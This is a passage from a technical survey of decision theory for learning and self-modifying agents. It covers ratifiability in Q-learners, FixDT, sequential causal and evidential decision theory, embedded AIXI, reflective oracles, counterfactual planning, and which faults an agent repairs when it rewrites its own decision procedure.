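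The learners keep an estimate of the reward for each action, called a Q-value, and choose the action with the highest estimate more and more often. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the reward for taking one box is 10 if the predictor expected that choice and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes adds 5 in either case. The predictor expects one box with the same probability that the policy takes one. An agent that always takes one box therefore gets 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5.

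The main theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The policy can then converge only to a ratifiable one, in which every action used is among the best available given that policy. If some other action were better, its estimate would eventually be higher and the learner would move towards it. Common learning methods satisfy the accuracy assumption if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner explores every action infinitely often, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

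In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a learner that converges earns 5 and can never settle on the policy that earns 10. This is partly due to exploration, through which a one-boxing learner keeps finding that taking both boxes would earn more. If the learner doesn't explore forever, the theorem requires only that the actions it actually uses be equally good, so it could settle on one box because it never tests taking both.

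When several policies are ratifiable, one of them can also be poor. Suppose a learner plays a game against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because the learner would get nothing if it alone switched to a. Yet each would get twice as much if their shared policy were always to choose a.

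Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous environment of this kind has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts only the policy, so choosing each city half the time is both ratifiable and optimal, with an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it occasionally explores, so it always strongly favours one city and can't converge to this policy. As its exploration declines, it gets almost no reward, because Death nearly always goes to the city the learner currently favours.

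A softmax learner does better because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A falling "temperature" makes it increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In an asymmetric version where going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there, the only ratifiable policy is to go there with probability 2/3. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs at each setting, softmax learners reliably converged to this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

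Slow cooling doesn't always help. The study constructs a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. A learner near that policy tends to move away from it, and softmax learners almost surely never converge in this problem.

The other case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own policy, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. A learner that always plays rock always draws, but paper would win, so it moves to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. No learner settled in five runs with each type. Even the share of games in which the ε-greedy learners had played rock kept oscillating, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type can converge in this game.

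Their theorems apply to learners that estimate the value of actions while the environment responds to whole policies. They suggest that a program could instead learn to estimate the reward of a whole policy. This would avoid these failures in principle, but it isn't yet clear whether it is practical.

### FixDT and the best self-fulfilling belief

Abram Demski's *FixDT* describes a decision theory in which the agent chooses among whole sets of beliefs. Demski credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and Garrabrant supplied the name, short for fixed-point decision theory. The agent starts with a function b that takes any probability distribution p and returns the distribution that would be accurate if the agent believed p. If the agent's beliefs had no effect on the world, b would return the same answer for every p. The agent then follows two rules:

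1. It may adopt only a distribution that its own beliefs don't refute, so that b(p) = p.
2. Among those distributions, it adopts the one with the highest expected value.

The designer connects the agent's motors to its beliefs, so that its arm, say, moves with whatever probability the agent assigns to that movement. The agent has no separate step for choosing an action. If the program with the two bills works this way, "I will take the $5" and "I will take the $10" are both self-fulfilling beliefs. Announcements can be self-fulfilling too, but here the agent, not a predictor, selects the fixed point, and it chooses the belief worth $10. It never has to condition on an action with probability 0, because it evaluates each belief as if it held that belief.

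These rules don't require an action to be ratifiable. With a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, the best self-fulfilling belief is "I will take one box, and it holds the million". In the Damascus example, every value of q is self-fulfilling, but Death finds the man each time, so each value is worth −q. FixDT therefore chooses q = 0 and stays. If Death could predict only the probability q, as in Bell and colleagues' version, FixDT would choose q = 0.475, which is worth about 4.51 on average, compared with 4.50 for CDT's equilibrium of q = 0.45.

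FixDT requires b to be continuous to guarantee that a fixed point exists. Without this requirement, the agent has no consistent probability to give the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than ½". The sentence is true if the agent gives it a probability below ½ and false otherwise, so b would have to jump from 1 to 0 at ½. A continuous b can only approximate this jump with a steep slope, so it has a fixed point near ½. Demski interprets the requirement as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself.

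The agent must also learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling, and Demski gives informal reasons to doubt that it can. It could learn this easily if it could try different probabilities and see the correct response to each, but it observes only what happens. He imagines an agent that mixes several hypotheses about b and gives more weight to those that pushed its probabilities towards what then happened.

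Suppose the program takes the $10 with exactly the probability p that it assigns to doing so. The true hypothesis is b(p) = p, so every p is a fixed point. Under a false hypothesis, b(p) = p/2. If the program gives any weight to the false hypothesis, the mixture has only one fixed point, p = 0. The program becomes certain that it will take the $5 and takes it. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so the false one never loses weight, and the program makes the self-confirming mistake that FixDT seemed to prevent.

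A different connection between belief and action would help. Suppose the program always takes the $10 if p is above ½ and the $5 if it is below. If the mixture puts p at 0.9, the program takes the $10 every time, which favours hypotheses that push p towards 1. Demski calls a fixed point like p = 1 attractive, because nearby beliefs produce results even closer to it. Beliefs near a repulsive fixed point produce results further from it, so experience counts against hypotheses that push p towards it. He expects that agents can learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones.

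However, attractive fixed points can be terrible. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank failures can start or prevent runs on banks. Whenever it issues a forecast, about 5% more runs occur than it predicted. If the network honestly raises its next forecast, still more runs follow. It could report 10% fewer than it expects, but then its figures would no longer be its real probabilities, and viewers who noticed the bias could add the 10% back.

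A designer can also make good beliefs attractive by building motors that shift the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. Demski objects that such motors, which must distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, already make part of the decision. A designer who accepts this, he says, might as well let them make all of it, which brings back the ordinary picture in which a separate step turns beliefs into actions. He thinks Caspar Oesterheld's decision markets may be the best remedy for untested predictions, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT.

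## Including the agent's own action in its model of the world

FixDT requires the agent to learn how its beliefs affect the world, and Demski doubts that an agent can learn this. Theorists of learning agents have studied two simpler designs. In one, the agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, so each action it takes can change its beliefs about everything else. In the other, the agent learns only how its surroundings respond to actions, and it plans without using any predictions about itself.

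### CDT and EDT over several steps

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The agent's model includes its observations, its own actions and a hidden state of the world that can influence both, so an action can be evidence about the hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues avoid EDT's division by zero by requiring the model to give every action a positive probability, although the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

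EDT has two sequential versions. In sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next action. In sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it also treats its plans for later actions as evidence. CDT has only one sequential version, because an intervention on an action is never evidence about the hidden state.

The two evidential theories disagree in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected, and an infected agent loses 10 unless it pays a doctor 4 for a cure. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and does so with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Under the model, infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time.

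Under both theories the agent would leave the kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of infection. They differ over the doctor:

- An SAEDT agent considers only what skipping the doctor implies. It expects to be infected and meet no kitten with probability 0.4, and to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. If it leaves the kitten alone, its chance of infection is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.29, so it pays the 4.
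- An SPEDT agent also treats its policy of leaving kittens alone as evidence. The two probabilities become 10/31 and 21/31, and skipping the doctor is worth about −3.55. It doesn't pay.

The SPEDT agent is wrong to treat its decision to leave the kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, because it would make the same decision if it were infected. If half of these agents are infected, they lose 5 on average by skipping the doctor.

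The disagreement also depends on a detail of the calculation. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but the model gives it a second, meaningless choice, which it answers "no" half the time. This makes a policy of always answering "no" look less typical of infected agents. Without the extra choice, the SPEDT agent would value skipping the doctor at about −5.12, and it would also pay to see the doctor.

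Another example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then taking one box is worth $500,000 under SAEDT, because the agent has already seen the contents when it chooses, so its choice gives no further evidence about them. The same plan is worth $990,000 under SPEDT, which counts the planned choice as evidence from the start. But an SPEDT agent rejects the plan as unstable, because it would take both boxes after looking. Under either theory, the agent therefore avoids looking and takes one box. A CDT agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking.

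Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. They add that their causal models leave out the logical link between two programs that run the same code. To represent that link, an agent needs hypotheses about a world that contains programs like itself.

### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard ideal of a learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. This requires unlimited computing power. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Because AIXI is not computable, none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI.

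The most direct way to put the agent into its own model is to have it predict its actions and observations as one alternating sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it on perhaps the simplest possible environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule, and the probability it gives the correct reward keeps dropping clearly below 1. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes.

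This result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions and that no program could compute their sequence. Joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it might produce such a sequence itself, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it ever would. They show that its predictions can fail, but not that the agent would choose badly when it selects its own actions.

The second condition concerns the agent's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1, with the remainder reserved for the possibility that the sequence stops. If a designer rescales them to add up to 1 and the interaction never ends, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

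Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth, which is game theorists' term for giving some positive weight to the way the world really works. The predictions of a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth converge on the truth. But a designer can't supply one by adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty for two players learning about each other. If we add player 1's policy to player 2's hypotheses, player 2's predictions change, and so does its best policy. Player 1 may then have no hypothesis that fits the new policy. Adding one can change player 1's policy as well, and the process starts again.

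### How a reflective oracle answers

Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, but unlike the halting oracle in Slepnev's agent, it can also answer questions about programs that call it.

Each question names a program and a number q, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than q. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

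1. If the probability is above q, it answers "yes".
2. If the probability is below q, it answers "no".
3. If the probability is exactly q, it may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The third rule handles programs that resemble the liar sentence. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". The oracle can't always answer "yes", because the program would then never output 1, and it can't always answer "no", because the program would then always output 1. The oracle must therefore answer "yes" half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

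A defiant agent thus cannot learn its action from the oracle, because the oracle gives only the probability of each action. For a compliant agent, by contrast, more than one answer can be correct. Suppose the program with the two bills asks the oracle whether it will take the $10 with probability greater than ½, then takes the $10 after "yes" and the $5 after "no". The oracle's rules allow it to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". Two reflective oracles could therefore lead the same program to take different bills, just as a predictor could by choosing which forecast to announce.

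Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that one can be approximated by a program whose estimates approach the oracle's answers over time. A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can consider worlds containing other agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think this version neatly resolves joint AIXI's problems. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

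### Predicting actions and observations together

That version of AIXI still keeps its beliefs about its surroundings separate from any beliefs about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues join the two. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a rule that gives probabilities both for what the agent does and for what it then observes. After taking action a, the agent revises the weight w of each universe λ before it sees the result:

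w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here h is the history so far, λ(a | h) is the probability of a in universe λ, and ρ(a | h) is the agent's overall probability of taking a. The agent then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe, and updates the weights again when the observation arrives. To choose an action, it makes these predictions for each option and takes the one with the highest expected reward, as SAEDT recommends.

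The first update lets the agent draw conclusions about others from its own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose the agent does not yet know what it will do. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is an exact copy and a 40% chance that it is a stranger who cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, it expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, that probability is 0.2. These are the same probabilities as against the imperfect copy discussed earlier, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it has not been told where its copies are.

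Meulemans and colleagues say such agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in. They do this only if they think their own policy and their surroundings may be related. An agent whose initial beliefs treat the two as independent behaves exactly like an agent with no joint model. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to treat the two as related, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

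The main results depend on two assumptions. The first, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. The second, the grain of truth, now requires the agent to give some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. If both hold, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations become accurate over time.

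When several such agents play a repeated game and see each other's moves, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others, and its predictions nearly match what happens. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, where they also agree about what would happen if one of them acted differently. In more general environments, where agents may not see everything, only a weaker, correlated form of the subjective result is proven.

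A "reflective universal inductor" is a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. It was constructed to show that an agent can meet the second assumption. It is an alternative to reflective oracles and covers all computable universes, but it remains an idealisation.

### Accurate predictions and the wrong bill

Both assumptions can hold while the agent makes the mistake with which the problem began. Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day and starts with three hypotheses:

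| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Chance of taking the $10 | What the $10 bill pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.5 | 0 | $10 |
| Slips | 0.4 | 1% | $0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 50% | $0, $5 or $10, equally likely |

Under every hypothesis, the $5 bill pays $5 on average. To value the $10, the agent conditions on taking it. This eliminates the first hypothesis and leaves the other two with weights in the ratio 0.004 to 0.05. The $10 is then worth about $4.63, so the agent takes the $5 and receives $5. That result is strong evidence against the random hypothesis, so the value of the $10 falls to about $3.39 on the second day and $1.31 on the third.

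The agent takes the $5 forever, so the first hypothesis is exactly right. Every history has a positive probability, and the agent's predictions of itself become nearly perfect. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, because under every hypothesis that survives taking the $10, the experiment is a loss or, at best, no gain. The outcome is consistent with the equilibrium result, which requires only that each policy be best according to the agent's own beliefs.

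The convergence theorem covers only what the agent will observe, and the agent never observes what taking the $10 would pay. As the agent learns to predict itself, the action it chooses becomes less informative, while its estimate for the action it rejects depends on hypotheses that are wrong about the agent. The grain of uncertainty prevents division by zero but does not prevent the self-confirming mistake.

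### Keeping self-knowledge out of the planning world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes the other approach, as part of a method for designing safety mechanisms such as emergency stop buttons. Holtman uses two diagrams to describe an agent, a "learning world" and a "planning world". The agent acts in the learning world and records what happens. From this record, its learning system builds a function L, which estimates the next state of the surroundings from their present state and the agent's action. The agent uses L to construct the planning world, finds the policy that earns the most reward there, and performs that policy's first action in the learning world.

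Each entry in the record also shows what the agent did in a particular state, so a second learning system could produce a function M that predicts the agent's own policy. Holtman acknowledges that such a system is possible but never uses M to build a planning world. Actions in the planning world are open choices, and the planner compares them regardless of how likely the agent is to take each one.

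This protects the agent in the example above. Suppose a planner of this kind uses the three hypotheses only to estimate what the bills pay. It can now consider taking the $10 without eliminating the first hypothesis, so it values the $10 at 0.5 × $10 + 0.4 × $0 + 0.1 × $5 = $5.50. The planner takes it, receives $10, and raises the weight of the first hypothesis to about 94%. If someone tells the planner that it will take the $5, it treats the forecast as one more fact about its surroundings, and it still takes the $10 as long as L correctly predicts what each bill pays. However, a planner that started with a low enough estimate of the $10 could still avoid it, and would then need exploration to discover the mistake.

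The planning world may still contain self-knowledge even if M is excluded. An agent with limited sensors has to infer the state of its surroundings, which may include its own hardware. Holtman notes that it might observe the hardware directly or read its own design documents on the internet. L could then predict what the hardware will do and work out what happens next from that prediction instead of from the action the planner is testing. Every action would appear to have the same result, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them.

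The record alone can't expose this fault, because a function that ignores the action may fit every past observation perfectly. Holtman therefore requires L to be approximately right for every combination of state and action, including those that have never occurred. A learning system that prefers simple functions will usually find such an L if the record is large enough, especially if the record includes random exploration.

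The design has a drawback when others predict or resemble the agent. L should treat an exact copy's present move as fixed, because the planner's action does not affect that move. The planner therefore chooses as a CDT agent does, defecting against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two agents that used the joint model and recognised each other as copies would cooperate.

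Experience would correct this only if the copies always made the same move. If they explore independently, each will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and will learn that doing so gives the highest reward. Bell and colleagues' learners similarly discover that taking both boxes earns more.

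## What rewriting the decision procedure can repair

Every design so far fails on some problem, and Soares and Fallenstein reject the hope that a designer can leave the repairs to the agent. An agent that can edit its code does have a reason to remove faults that cost it money, and choosing how to make decisions is itself a decision. But the agent judges each possible successor by its present decision procedure, so it repairs only what counts as a fault by that procedure's standards.

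### When the predictor reads the code

Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem this evening, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. At noon, the agent can install a successor that will make the choice. The predictor scans the agent's code once, predicts the evening's choice from the scan, and fills the opaque box accordingly.

If the scan takes place at 1 p.m., the predictor reads the successor's code. The choice of successor is then one of the causes of what the box contains. CDT counts this effect, so it gives the successors the values that EDT gives the two choices:

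- a one-boxing successor is worth $990,000
- a two-boxing successor is worth $11,000

CDT therefore installs the one-boxing successor. It would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to do so.

If the scan took place at 11 a.m., nothing the agent does at noon can affect the box. Under CDT, a two-boxing successor is then worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing one, so the agent keeps its two-boxing policy. But the predictor could have worked out from the 11 a.m. code what the agent would install at noon, so if the agent were going to install a one-boxer, the box would probably be full. CDT's calculation excludes this connection because it isn't causal, and the agent gets $11,000 on average.

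Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the program that CDT would write for itself. This program takes one box if the predictor examined it directly, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and inferred what that agent would write.

Some LessWrong readers doubted that a CDT agent would bother to make an exception for early scans. It would if its successor could tell when the scan happened, because by CDT's calculation the exception earns an extra $1,000 at no cost. If the successor can't tell, it needs one policy for both cases. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $979,000 if the scan comes after noon and loses $1,000 if it came before. The agent therefore prefers a one-boxing successor if the probability of a late scan is above 1 in 980.

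The time of day matters only because it usually shows what the rewrite can influence. A predictor that fills the box at 6 p.m. using a copy of the code saved at 11 a.m. counts as early.

Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. Both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play each other at time 4. At time 1, the agent expects a payoff of 2 from becoming a cooperator and 1 from staying as it is, because both copies will inherit its code. If it doesn't rewrite itself then, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed at time 3, so neither expects to gain from becoming a cooperator and both defect.

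The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but it holds different things fixed when comparing its options. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" because an agent that expects such a problem will choose to stop using CDT.

Further rewriting doesn't complete the repair. A CDT agent rewriting itself at noon today wants a successor that makes every later choice the way it would have been best to commit to at noon. Arbital points out that any programs this successor writes will also keep noon as their reference point, so a second rewrite tomorrow won't change how the agent responds to a scan from this morning. If the agent delays its first rewrite until tomorrow, it also gives up the benefit of one-boxing against predictors that scan it this afternoon.

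### Paying to avoid a repair

An agent can lose a great deal by treating early scans as fixed. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has the original code of a stock-trading program and has written a virus that would cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. Once the researcher deploys the virus, only a payment of $100 million within a day can stop it. The researcher will deploy it only if the program seems sure to pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

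If the program were going to install the patch, the researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave the program alone. But a CDT program treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. If the researcher has predicted a refusal, the patch makes no difference. If the researcher has predicted payment, the virus is coming, and the patch would raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. The program therefore rejects the patch. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the patch. The researcher foresees that the program will reject the patch, deploys the virus and collects the money.

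Under CDT, installing the patch earlier would be no better. The researcher bases the prediction on the code as its programmers first wrote it, so no later change can causally affect the prediction.

EDT would accept this patch, because installing it is evidence that the researcher predicted a refusal. But EDT stops making useful repairs once the agent has received certain news. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, another trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a message demanding $100 million, and explaining the rule for sending it, in only two cases: if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program will refuse.

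After reading the message, an EDT program calculates that paying would mean there is no scandal and a total loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. It pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the same program can compare two successors:

| Successor | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
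|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on demand | Gets the demand and loses $100 million | Gets no demand and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuses | Gets no demand and loses nothing | Gets the demand and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

EDT recommends installing the successor that refuses, even if the researcher has already read the code. But once the demand has arrived, EDT recommends keeping the code that pays. So CDT fails to repair the decision procedure when the rewrite can no longer influence the prediction, and EDT can fail to repair it when the agent has already seen the relevant evidence.

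The effect of a rewrite depends on the decision problem as well as the decision theory. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which agent designs preserve themselves when they can modify their own code. Its formal framework does not model time explicitly, so if a rewrite can affect only the future, the particular decision problem specifies that.

### Announcements the agent has already heard

Timing matters in the same way when the prediction is revealed. Suppose a predictor announces whether a program will take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and keeps the other one. If the program always takes the bill that is announced, the predictor can announce the $5 bill and keep the $10. Now suppose the program can rewrite itself at noon, using CDT to choose its successor. If the predictor will read the code and make its announcement at 1 p.m., the program can install a successor that always takes the $10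 bill. The only accurate announcement is then that the successor will take the $10 bill, so the successor gets $10.

If the program heard "you will take the $5" at 11 a.m., a rewrite can't change what it heard, but the program can still install the successor that takes the $10, which makes the forecast false. A predictor that is always right would therefore not have made this announcement to a program that was going to rewrite itself this way. But if the predictor can be wrong, and the payoff depends only on which bill the program takes, a late rewrite gains as much as an early one.

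Rewriting the decision procedure doesn't help an agent once the predictor has acted on its forecast. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that sees an empty large box can rewrite itself to take only the large box whenever it sees that box full. The box in front of it stays empty, and the new policy helps only in later cases where a predictor hasn't yet decided whether to fill the box.

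An EDT agent that fully trusts the 11 a.m. announcement can infer that it won't install the successor that takes the $10. It then divides by zero when it tries to calculate the expected value of that rewrite.

### The five-and-ten argument for successors

An agent that reasons with proofs can also learn which successor it will install. Let S5 be a program that takes the $5 and S10 a program that takes the $10. The agent installs one of them, and the universe runs it and pays out the bill it takes. The argument below extends the spurious proof that Demski and Garrabrant gave for the two bills. They did not apply their proof to successors.

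The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x is greater than y:

"If the agent installs S5, the universe pays x, and if the agent installs S10, the universe pays y."

It installs S5 if it finds such a proof and S10 otherwise. Let P be this sentence with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds a proof of P, or of another sentence with x greater than y, and installs S5.
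3. S5 takes the $5, so the universe pays 5. The first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not install S10, so the second half of P is a conditional with a false antecedent. It is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can check this from the code of the agent, the universe and S5.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. With a long enough search, the agent finds a proof and installs S5.

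The argument doesn't depend on the code of S10, so even if S10 were the best decision procedure anyone has written, the agent would still prove that installing it yields nothing. As in the original problem, the agent chooses the option that requires a proof.

This makes it unsafe for the agent to follow the cautious-looking rule of keeping its present code unless it can prove that a rewrite is better. If S10 is the present code and S5 is the rewrite, the agent finds the spurious proof that S5 is better and replaces a good program with a worse one. The opposite rule, accepting a rewrite unless the agent can prove that its present code is better, also fails. If S5 is the present code and S10 is the rewrite, the agent finds the same spurious proof and keeps the worse program.

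A chicken rule for successors would block the argument, because a sound proof system could then never prove that the agent rejects S10. But the Troll Bridge problem also applies to successors. Suppose S10 works perfectly unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a saboteur corrupts it during installation. If we replace "cross" with "install S10" in the logical version of Troll Bridge, the agent proves that installing S10 would end in disaster, so it turns down an upgrade that is safe if PA is consistent.

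The agent could instead avoid the spurious proof by putting S10 in the universe's agent slot and working out the resulting payoff. But this method has the same drawback as CDT, because changing the program in the slot doesn't change an old scan of the agent's code or any prediction based on that scan.

### Which faults the first agent passes on

An EDT agent that gives every successor a positive probability can still misjudge a good one. If it believes it would rewrite itself only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it counts the damage against the rewrite and keeps its code.

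The table shows what each way of choosing a successor can repair.

| How the agent chooses | Faults it can remove | Faults it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with a correct causal graph | Bad policies towards predictions that the rewrite can influence | Two-boxing against predictors that used earlier code |
| EDT | Bad policies towards news that has not yet arrived | Bad responses to news it already has, and any fault whose repair it is certain, or nearly certain, not to make |
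| The proof search above | Only faults that S5 happens to lack | Any fault in S5 |

CDT does best on the two bills because it installs S10 whatever it believed beforehand. But an agent with the wrong causal graph would also use that graph to judge the repair. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, a designer who asks a system to find a better decision theory must already trust the system to make that decision.

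### What counts as a fair problem

Even an agent that could evaluate every successor correctly would not find one that did best in every situation. For any program, a predictor could pay $1,000,000 to all other programs and nothing to that one. A guarantee that a successor will do well therefore needs a fairness condition, which limits what the payoffs can depend on.

The strictest proposed condition allows payoffs to depend only on actions the agent has already taken. Problems that meet it are called action-determined. No procedure does better than CDT on these problems, so a CDT agent that expects only such problems has no reason to rewrite itself. The condition excludes Newcomb's problem because the predictor acts before the agent does.

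A broader condition also allows payoffs to depend on what the agent will choose, but not on how it reaches that choice. Newcomb's problem then counts as fair, or decision-determined. Nozick's original version does not quite qualify, because his predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

This condition covers only decisions that the agent actually faces, so, read strictly, it excludes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, the payoff depends on what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and an agent that finds the box empty never makes that decision. Defenders of FDT use a looser condition that lets payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, and they count the transparent version as fair.

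An agent that knows what each choice leads to in a decision-determined problem can make the best choice and never needs to rewrite itself. But a program that has found a spurious proof lacks this knowledge. The fairness condition rules out hostile environments, but it does not give the agent sound counterfactuals.

It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is fair. Soares and Fallenstein describe Vladimir Slepnev's game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is very good at prediction, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

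The human is responding to the agent's reputation as a type of program. Another program that would write the same numbers but lacked this reputation might face a more cautious opponent, so the game seems unfair. If the human had instead worked out how the agent would respond to a 9, the payoffs would depend only on the agent's behaviour. The agent would still get $1, but the game would be fair by the looser condition.

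### Results from provability logic

Posts from 2014 and 2015 that build on *A primer on provability logic* make fairness precise enough to prove theorems about it. They describe an agent by a list of sentences, one for each available action, exactly one of which is true. A decision problem is a rule that assigns an outcome to each such agent. The problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, for agents a and b and a problem P:

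(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

A problem is provably extensional if the logic of provability proves this statement.

The condition excludes the following problem. A bill pays $10 only if PA proves that the agent takes it. One program always takes the bill. Another uses an oracle to check whether PA is consistent, and takes the bill only if it is. If PA is consistent, both programs take the bill. PA can prove that the first program does so, but it cannot prove this about the second without proving its own consistency. The programs take the same action but receive different amounts, so the problem is not extensional.

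The main negative result is that extensionality still doesn't allow any procedure of this kind to do best everywhere. Take any such procedure T that must choose between two envelopes. The problem works in three steps:

1. It determines which envelope T would take in this very problem. A fixed-point theorem allows the problem to refer to itself in this way.
2. If the agent takes the same envelope as T, it gets $5.
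3. If the agent takes the other envelope, it gets $10.

T therefore gets $5. If T takes the left envelope, every agent gets $5 for taking the left and $10 for taking the right, so the problem is extensional. A trivial program that always takes the right envelope gets $10. T in effect faces the five-and-ten problem with the $10 in whichever envelope it leaves behind.

If T had produced a different output, the $10 would have been in a different envelope, and T would still have received $5. But if another program had replaced T while the problem still referred to T, that program could have received $10. Choosing a successor is this kind of replacement, so T would gain from installing a different program before facing the envelopes.

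Modal UDT, the proof-searching version of UDT discussed earlier, chooses optimally on any provably extensional problem if a suitable finite set of true axioms is added to PA. These axioms can be that PA is consistent, that PA with this first axiom is consistent, and so on. For each problem, once enough of these axioms are added, modal UDT gets the best available outcome, and adding more of them doesn't change that.

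The number of extra axioms required depends on the problem. Modal UDT based on PA alone fails when the envelopes are arranged against it, while a version with enough extra axioms gets the $10. But that stronger version fails on another envelope problem, which an even stronger version can solve. An agent could therefore keep finding better successors for particular problems without ever reaching one that is best for all of them. These theorems also assume that the agent can find every proof that exists, which no real program can do.

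One commenter thought that the envelope problem reveals a limit on computation more than a fault in judgement. A program that takes the opposite envelope has to work out what T does, so it must compute for longer than T. If someone told T the other program's answer, T could do equally well. FDT's defenders similarly think that a game whose goal is to act differently from an FDT agent is unfair to FDT, even though everyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff. They suggest comparing it with a game whose goal is to act differently from a CDT agent, but they have no general method for matching such games. They know of no fair problem in which an FDT agent would want to replace its procedure, though they have not proved that none exists.

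### Whether the better program is the more rational one

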